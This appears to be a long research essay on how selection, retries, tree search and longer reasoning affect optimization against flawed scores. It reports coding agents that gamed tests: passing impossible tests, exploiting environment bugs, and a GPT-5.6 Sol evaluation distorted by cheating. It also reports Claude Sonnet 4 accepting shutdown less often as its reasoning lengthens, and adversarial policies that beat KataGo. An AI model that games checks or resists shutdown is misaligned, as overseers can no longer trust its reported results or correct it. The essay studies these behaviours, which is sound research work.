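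More attempts can still be useful if the developer also makes the check stricter. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches were scored by a language model. With only one attempt per problem, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the scorer rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a stricter threshold became worthwhile. A stricter check lowers the wrong share if it reduces q by a larger factor than p. Retrying against the same check never does this.

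### When the agent reads the failure message

After a failure, real coding agents read which test failed and what result it expected, then revise the code instead of starting afresh. This usually raises p, but it can also raise q, because the agent now has information about the check as well as the task. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, and its chance of a wrong pass starts at 1 per cent and doubles after each failure. It then has an 82 per cent chance of passing within seven attempts, compared with 7 per cent if the attempts were independent. The n-fold bound on selection no longer applies, as with the loops that feed winners back to the model.

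*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran such a loop on 220 patches that had failed automatically generated tests. The model revised 22 of them until they passed, but 14 of those still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model saw only whether its patch had passed, its patches fitted the generated tests less closely, and slightly fewer passed the hidden ones. Details about a failure evidently help the model both solve the task and fit the generated tests.

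*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a model whose patch passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may have made a mistake rather than cheated. To distinguish mistakes from cheating, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. Correct code can't pass, so p is zero by design and every pass counts as cheating.

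The agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one wrong result. The two SWE-bench figures are far above the 1 per cent in the shop's example, although they cover up to ten submissions per task rather than a single attempt.

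Feedback accounted for only a small part of the cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33 to 38 per cent on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while honest passes on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent. But the agents could read the tests in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of knowing what the check requires. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also reduced honest passes.

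Instructions mattered much more than the number of submissions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under the loosest instructions, which were to pass all the tests, and in 1 per cent under the strictest, which were to stop and explain any faulty test. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench, where the 54 per cent rate was measured under strict instructions and looser ones gave 66 per cent. Giving agents a formal way to stop and ask for a person lowered the SWE-bench rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, another OpenAI model, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

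Zhong and colleagues therefore found large changes in q while the check stayed the same. Policies also differ widely in how often they cheat. On another set of tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in none of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 but in 13.9 per cent of those by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the claim that the policy stops mattering once a developer adds selection. It is less reassuring about long loops, because an agent that cheats too rarely for a benchmark to detect can still produce a wrong pass after hundreds of attempts at a task it can't do.

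### Longer tasks

The experiments so far mostly involve small pieces of code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 whole systems, from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run tests of each feature, but a hidden set of tests combined the same features as a real user would. A system that met the specification would pass both sets.

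Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower and varied widely. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed when combined, such as database commands that couldn't use each other's results.

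That may explain why weaker models did worse in *SpecBench*, while more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. *SpecBench* mostly measures whether an agent can build a coherent system, and *ImpossibleBench* measures what an agent does when honest work can't pass the check.

Further search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In one run, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced an exploit that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the exploit because it selected the highest visible score. A loop that required every test to pass would have rejected both programs and continued.

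Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent could do the work but lacked the signal, and can backfire when the work is beyond it. The same risk follows from the retry formula when p is low.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

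| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

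The size of the jump suggests that many of the cheating attempts passed on long tasks, where honest success is least common. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it also had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. A high pass rate on such tasks would have been very weak evidence that the model could do them.

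## Why search improves play in Go and chess

Before each move, the best Go and chess programs examine thousands of possible future positions and steer towards the ones that an evaluator, often a neural network, scores highest. The evaluator makes mistakes, yet the programs play better with more search. They are the strongest counterexample to the claim that search always turns a policy into a harmful maximizer of a flawed score.

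In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind (2017) reports that its program AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against an earlier version that had beaten a human champion. For any position, its neural network produces a policy over moves and a value, which estimates who will win on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The value is the proxy score here, and the true value is the result the position really leads to.

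Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search adds in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Their program was rated 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same network with search. The comparison understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its policy by imitating the moves that search chose.

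### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current position and branches into possible moves and replies. For each move a in a position s, the program records the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has evaluated after that move. It then repeats three steps, which together make one simulation:

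1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion and evaluation: it adds that position to the tree, and the network supplies a value and a probability for each legal move.
3. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move and includes the new value in each average. A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of the value changes with each turn.

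U is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum counts the visits to all moves in the position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The table gives an invented example with three legal moves, 100 simulations so far and c = 1.

| Move | Policy's probability | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
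|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 30% | 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The next simulation explores B. If B keeps its high average, it will soon have more visits than A. If the search finds a strong reply to B, B's average drops and later simulations explore other moves.

When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average evaluation. A move that scores very well in its first three evaluations will therefore be chosen only if its average stays high enough for the search to keep returning to it. In best-of-n, by contrast, a single high score is enough for an output to be selected.

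### Exact rules and true results

Search may succeed in Go because the game has exact rules. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero those rules, so every sequence it examined could occur in a real game, and any simulated game that reached the end was scored by its actual result. But early in a game hardly any simulation reaches the end, so nearly all the scores come from the neural network.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, shows that search can work without exact rules. It learns a model of the game that takes a possible move and an internal description of the current position, and predicts the description of the next position. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained this model to predict five moves ahead. MuZero still played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor,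 which searched with the real rules.

In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model matched a search with the real rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed up to 10 seconds per search, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. The longer searches looked further ahead than the model had in training, which could have let its errors build up, but the errors did little damage.

Planning with a learned model helped much less in Atari video games. Scores rose slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, planning with the learned model improved on the policy alone, but by much less than planning with the real dynamics. In the Atari game Breakout, planning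 with the learned model did not improve on the policy. So an inaccurate model can remove most of the benefit of search, even when it doesn't make results worse.

True game results matter more to search than exact rules. MuZero doesn't know the rules during its search, but it learned its values from the real results of finished games. Abramson's experiment, described below, also suggests that true results inside the search tree can keep deep search from going wrong.

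### Averaging over many evaluations

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give another explanation in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network occasionally makes large errors, but Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so those errors tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs use minimax search, which works back from the furthest positions and gives each position the highest value among its moves on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Minimax can therefore carry the largest error back to the current position.

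Suppose 1,000 positions are equally good, and the network's values for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of the 1,000 values will typically be wrong by about 0.01, but the highest value will typically be too high by nearly 1. Averaging helps much less if the errors have a common cause. If a tenth of their variance comes from a feature that all 1,000 positions share, the average will typically be wrong by about 0.1, and evaluating more positions will hardly reduce that error.

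AlphaZero's results in chess fit this explanation. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while the minimax program Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Extra thinking time also improved its play more than Stockfish's.

But averaging can't be essential, because minimax programs also play better when they search deeper. That holds for learned evaluators too. Silver, Hubert and colleagues mention an earlier program, DeepChess, that combined a neural network with minimax and played at the level of a strong grandmaster. Stockfish added a neural network to its minimax search in 2020. Monte Carlo tree search also becomes more like minimax as it runs, because it gives a growing share of its visits to each player's best move.

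### An opponent who refutes overrated moves

Search in Go and chess takes the opponent's replies into account. If the network overrates a move, the search looks for the opponent's strongest reply to it. Suppose three replies refute the move and the network badly overrates one position in 100, with independent errors. A search one reply deep will then miss all three refutations only once in a million cases. Best-of-n has no opponent, so it picks the output with the highest score without any step that would lower an overrated output's score.

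The opponent's replies also create a new kind of error. A good move may allow 30 replies, and if the network underrates even one of the resulting positions, the search will rate the move as bad. With the same error rate as before, this happens 26 per cent of the time. The search therefore selects for overestimates on the program's turns and underestimates on the opponent's.

In some games those errors accumulate, and deeper search makes decisions worse. Dana Nau, a computer scientist who wrote his 1979 dissertation on this effect, called it pathology. A toy game shows how it happens. Each position offers two moves, and a position is lost for the player to move if both lead to positions won for the opponent. The positions at the bottom of the tree are won or lost at random, independently. If 38.2 per cent of them are lost for the player to move, then 61.8 per cent are won, and the share lost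 at every level above is also 38.2 per cent, because 0.618² is 0.382.

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10 per cent of the bottom positions. One level up, minimax mistakes a lost position for a won one if the evaluator misjudges either of the two moves, which happens 19 per cent of the time. Errors on won positions fall to 7 per cent, but the overall error rate rises to 11.7 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives the following results for the position at the top.

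| Levels of minimax search | Chance of misjudging the top position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 39% |

At ten levels, the program would do slightly better if it skipped the search and always answered "won", which is wrong 38 per cent of the time.

Chess and Go differ from this toy game in ways that seem to matter. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator that gives only a few different scores. In the toy game, neighbouring positions have nothing in common and the evaluator returns only "won" or "lost". In chess, a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead two moves later, and evaluators give many different scores. *Research Re: search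 & Re-search* (2024), a thesis on minimax, likewise says that deeper search works poorly unless a position's value correlates strongly with the values of the positions that follow it.

Whether search helps also depends on where in the tree true results appear. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first presented in 1985), Abramson ran a program with two evaluators, one that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree and one that recognized them at various levels. The program showed pathology only with the first. Chess has checkmates at every depth, so a search can use actual results to correct some of the evaluator's mistakes.

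Pathology also occurs in real games, although it is uncommon in them. Nau and colleagues found it in certain sub-games of chess and in variations of Kalah, a game played with seeds and pits. So having an opponent in the search tree doesn't guarantee that more search helps.

### A policy that limits what the search tries

The policy also restricts Monte Carlo tree search, because the bonus U directs visits towards moves that the policy considers likely. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe this restriction exactly. They show that the shares of visits in AlphaZero's search approximate the distribution y that maximizes

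Σ_a Q(a)·y(a) − λ × KL[policy, y]

The first term rewards high average values and the second penalizes distance from the policy. For a fixed set of values, the solution is

y(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so the policy's influence fades as the search runs longer. The table applies the formula to the three moves from the earlier example, assuming that their average values stay the same.

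| Simulations | A (value 0.10) | B (value 0.20) | C (value 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| 800 | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 94% | under 1% |
| 1,000,000 | under 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

With enough simulations, this search becomes a maximizer of the average value. It stays close to the policy only while the number of simulations is limited.

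The penalty also gives less protection against rare moves than its name suggests. It measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one used for best-of-n, averaging over the policy's moves instead of the search's. The penalty is therefore large when the search abandons a move that is likely under the policy, but fairly small when the search makes a rare move common. If one move's value is 0.5 higher than all the others, the formula gives it over 90 per cent of the visits after 800 simulations, whether the policy's probability for it was one in a thousand or one in a million. By comparison, best-of-800 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most one in 1,250.

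However, the formula assumes the values are known, but the search has to try a move before it can estimate its value. AlphaGo Zero starts every untried move with an average value of 0. If the best alternative has an average of 0.1 and c is 1, the search first tries a move when P × √N exceeds about 0.1. That takes 10,000 simulations for a move with a probability of one in a thousand, and ten billion for a move with a probability of one in a million. Even if the first evaluation is far too high, the move then needs about as many visits as the best alternative already has before the program will play it. The search examines replies during those visits, so it has thousands of chances to discover the mistake.

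Experiments with MuZero support the idea that the policy protects the search from errors. *What model does MuZero learn?* compared planning guided by the policy with planning that treated all moves as equally likely. In most tasks, removing the policy harmed planning more when the search used the learned model than when it used the real dynamics. The policy apparently kept the search in situations where the learned model was fairly accurate.

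### Training on what the search finds

AlphaGo Zero's network learns from games in which search chose every move. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it, the program loses games from there, and training lowers the network's estimate of such positions. Training is therefore most likely to correct the errors that search would exploit. In the longer of two training runs, the program played 29 million such games. It also added random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search, so that even unlikely moves had some chance of being tried.

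Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted the winners of professional games better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained player became stronger at Go within a day of training. Accuracy on positions from human games evidently didn't guarantee strong play. The two players also had different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value network.

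This kind of training corrects errors only in positions that the program reaches when playing itself. Researchers tested what happens in other positions by training an opponent to look for the program's weaknesses.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is a free program that uses the same kind of search and training as AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

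The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo with different amounts of search, where one visit is one simulation.

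| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall fall is clear.

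KataGo lost less often when it searched more, so the attack is not a case of overoptimization. It does show that search can leave a serious error almost uncorrected. Averaging and refutation probably both fail here because the ring is on the board in nearly all the positions the search examines, so nearly all the evaluations share the mistake. The opponent's winning reply is in the tree, but the network doesn't rate it as winning until the capture is very close.

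A person can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. Human players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the attack under way. Soon the original adversary won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. This supports the training explanation, because a small number of games from the neglected positions fixed an error that a million visits of search had not. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

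Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on prepared positions, which had continued for much longer by then. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

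| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
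| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. This attack and the separately trained adversary in the table win less often when KataGo searches more. Other adversaries still win about half the time or more at 65,536 visits.

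All the defences failed against at least one new adversary, but they made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final program usually beat every earlier adversary, and it was much harder to exploit at high search budgets than the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, and that the bottleneck is finding them.

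The variations between ring attacks are subtle to a human player and don't make the attacks much harder to counter, but the network did not generalize well from one variation to another. Training a scorer on the outputs that fooled it may therefore correct its scores for those outputs but not for similar ones.

### Searching a language model against a reward model

The table lists the conditions that could protect search in games and compares them with the conditions for a language model whose outputs a reward model selects.

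| Protective condition | Go and chess programs | Language model with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for what follows each choice | Yes, or an accurate learned substitute | For the text, but not for its effects |
| True results | At the end of games and throughout training | No |
| Averaging over many evaluations | In Monte Carlo tree search, but not in minimax | Not in best-of-n |
| A policy that limits what the search tries | In AlphaZero and similar programs | Yes |
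| An opponent who refutes overrated choices | Yes | No |
| A scorer trained on what the search finds | Yes | Only in part, and only in some systems |

The policy is the only condition that clearly carries over from Go and chess. In a single selection, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, which protects against rare outputs more firmly than tree search does.

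Averaging is easy to add when several outputs can share an answer, as in weighted voting, or when a tree search scores many continuations of the same partial solution. But if a reward model overrates confident answers, averaging its scores over 1,000 of them gives a precise estimate that is still too high.

An opponent is harder to supply. A developer could have a second model look for faults in each draft, but something would still have to judge whether the faults were real. In Go, the final position determines who won, but the judge of a written answer would usually be another imperfect scorer, unless the task allows something like a proof checker.

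The most important difference is probably in training. Search can work without exact rules, as in MuZero, or without averaging, as in Stockfish. But AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all learned to evaluate positions from the actual results of games played with search. A reward model usually learns from people's opinions of outputs that weren't selected for high scores, so its errors on the kinds of outputs that selection favors have had little correction. WebGPT's training was somewhat closer to that of the game systems, since its reward model also learned from comparisons of best-of-n answers, but the labels were still opinions.

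The boot shop would come closest to AlphaGo Zero's method by retraining its click predictor on sales and unsubscribes. But a shop that sends one email a week would have 52 results after a year, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in about 40 days.

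## Longer reasoning without an outside scorer

In every method so far, something outside the language model selects which outputs to keep. A reasoning model doesn't need an outside scorer. It is trained to write out its working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Users can often ask for more working, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, but they still get a single answer.

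### Is a chain of thought a search?

Suppose the shop asks a reasoning model for the boot email. The trace might list five subject lines, note that "Problem with your order" would get the most clicks but annoy customers, and settle on "20% off boots until Sunday". Like best-of-5, this process has candidates, a judgement and a choice, but here all three are text in one sample. No program scored the candidates or made sure that the top one won, so the model could have praised one subject line and then used another. Best-of-n favours high scores by construction, but it is a hypothesis that models have learned to do the same when they reason.

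The n-fold bound doesn't apply either, because the user gets an ordinary draw from the policy. What has changed is the policy. A reasoning model first draws a trace z and then an answer y, so the probability of an answer to a request x is

P(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where π stands for the model's probabilities. Longer traces change the terms of this sum, and nothing limits by how much. Suppose a model multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly once in 10,000 attempts when it answers immediately, and 99 times in 100 when it writes out the working. The right answer has become 9,900 times as likely in a single sample. A deceptive email could in principle gain as much. A developer who has measured how rarely a model writes extreme outputs with reasoning switched off therefore has to measure again at the reasoning lengths that customers use.

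### What training puts in the scorer's place

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) defines the training objective as the average of a reward R(x, y), which depends on the request and the final answer but not on the reasoning trace. A typical version, in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025), gives one point for a correct answer and one for the required format.

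This reward reinforces whatever kind of trace tends to end in a correct answer. If traces that substitute a candidate solution back into the equation are correct more often, training makes such checks more common. The model could acquire something like an internal verifier that nobody designed, learned from actual results as AlphaGo Zero's value estimates were.

A reward based only on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as sound reasoning. Fan and colleagues describe an audio model, trained with this kind of reward, that counted three telephone rings in its reasoning trace and then answered "2". So the trace doesn't always determine the answer, and reading it may not reveal what the model is selecting for. Any checking habits learned in mathematics and programming would also have to carry over to writing a sales email.

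Training may not produce an optimizer at all. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out, digit by digit, the steps an optimization program takes towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, but their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error. They learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is a toy experiment, but it separates having a goal from pursuing it effectively, and a maximizer needs both.

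### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in three ways. In the controlled setup, they gave the model a token budget and a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told it to use all its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural setup, they didn't mention length in the prompt. They drew five answers to each question and ranked them from the shortest reasoning trace to the longest. In the cautioned setup, they gave the model a budget but told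 it that it didn't have to use all of it.

The table describes the five main tasks and the results for some of the models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Results as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractors | Count two items, such as an apple and an orange, despite irrelevant probability statements | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. With five distractors, R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup. o3 changed little. |
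| Counting with code distractors | The same, with irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled setup. o3 started lower and improved. R1 was fairly stable. |
| Famous paradoxes | Answer a trivial question worded like a well-known puzzle | Opus 4 and R1 got worse in both main setups. o3 was fairly stable in the natural one. |
| Predicting grades | Estimate a student's grade from hours of study, sleep, stress and other habits | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse in the controlled setup. Qwen3-32B improved. |
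| Zebra puzzles | Work out from a list of clues who has which property, on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 | All nine models got worse in the natural setup. Several improved in the controlled one. |

The Claude models were the most easily distracted. Their traces often started with the irrelevant details, moved to the simple answer, and then returned to the details. OpenAI's models mostly ignored the distractors but were misled by familiar wording. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and started calculating. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognize.

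The open models' results varied more. On the mathematical distractors, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved in the controlled setup and got worse in the natural one. R1 had the steepest decline there, and its accuracy on the zebra puzzles also fell sharply.

In the grades task, hours of study correlated most strongly with actual grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, the decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini.

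The natural setup can't show that longer reasoning causes wrong answers, because an early mistake could both lengthen a trace and make a wrong answer more likely. Results on the zebra puzzles suggest this happens, since Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did better when told to reason for longer but worse when their traces happened to be long. The longest traces contained many hypothesis tests and repeated doubts about earlier deductions, while the shortest went through the clues in order.

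The controlled setup has a different weakness, because telling a model to use every token may push it to find some use for the distractors. This can't fully explain the decline, since the Claude models also got worse on the mathematical distractors in the natural and cautioned setups.

Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no real decline in accuracy on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant information, although their traces stayed under 1,000 tokens. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about 2 percentage points. Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to find failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in normal use.

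### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety, such as seeking power or accepting changes to one's goals. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about self-preservation. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, and it must say whether it is okay with that.

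In the controlled setup, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning got longer. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at 71 to 72 per cent. Most results on the other 14 sets were flat or noisy.

The content of Sonnet 4's answers also changed. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms. With 16,384 tokens, its language became more emotional. It often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated.

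The model was answering a questionnaire and took no action to avoid being switched off. Its answers also don't show that it was selecting them for their survival value. With two options, random answers would accept shutdown half the time, so a fall from 60 to 47 per cent could partly reflect less consistent answers. Hägele and colleagues give an example in which Sonnet 4 answered the same question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. The change in tone suggests that more than randomness was involved.

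Asking each question many times at each budget would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is becoming less consistent, its answers to each question should split more evenly. If it is developing a firmer preference, it should refuse the same questions nearly every time. Either way, a safety test that used only short reasoning would have missed the change.

### Stronger optimization or plain error?

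Longer reasoning would count as stronger optimization only if it consistently moved answers towards higher ratings by some standard while their true value fell. If answers get worse in no particular direction, the model is just making more mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues measured this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that repeated answers to a question have in common, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. If a model picks the same wrong option 30 times out of 30, its error is all bias. One study usually drew at least 30 answers per question from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, on science questions, general knowledge, software tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

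This could simply mean that harder questions produce both longer traces and more scattered mistakes. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion, and notes that the main experiment groups questions by average reasoning length. Another experiment partly addresses this by comparing longer and shorter traces for the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer traces, while accuracy was similar. But as with the zebra puzzles, confusion may cause long traces rather than result from them. When the researchers requested more reasoning, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

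RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper calls this share "incoherence" and then shifts to the word's everyday meaning. This matters here because a system can pursue one goal consistently and still fail in a different way each time.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no significant mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about maximizers. They worry that, with a badly specified objective, bias would come to dominate as models become more capable. A model trained on predicted clicks would have such an objective, so scattered errors on science questions are little reassurance about the emails it would write.

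Ghosal and colleagues also attribute the decline to a wider spread of answers. They made three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 reason for longer by replacing the stop marker with the word "Wait" each time a model produced it. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. They also measured the variety of the smallest model's answers, which kept growing.

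Their explanation treats answers as points on a line, normally distributed around a mean that is a distance D from the best answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers and w is the width of the region that earns a high reward, the average reward is proportional to

exp(−D² / (2(w² + σ²))) / √(w² + σ²)

The average reward peaks when w² + σ² = D². Suppose D is 2 and w is 1. As σ grows from 0.5 to 1.7, more answers land near the best one and the average reward rises by about two-thirds. By σ = 6, the answers are so scattered that the average reward is lower than it was at σ = 0.5. The mean of the answers stays the same throughout, so Ghosal and colleagues call the early improvement an illusion.

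The model explains the decline better than the improvement. The test problems have exact answers, so spreading guesses more widely would rarely produce the right number. It is more likely that the first few hundred extra tokens corrected some mistakes.

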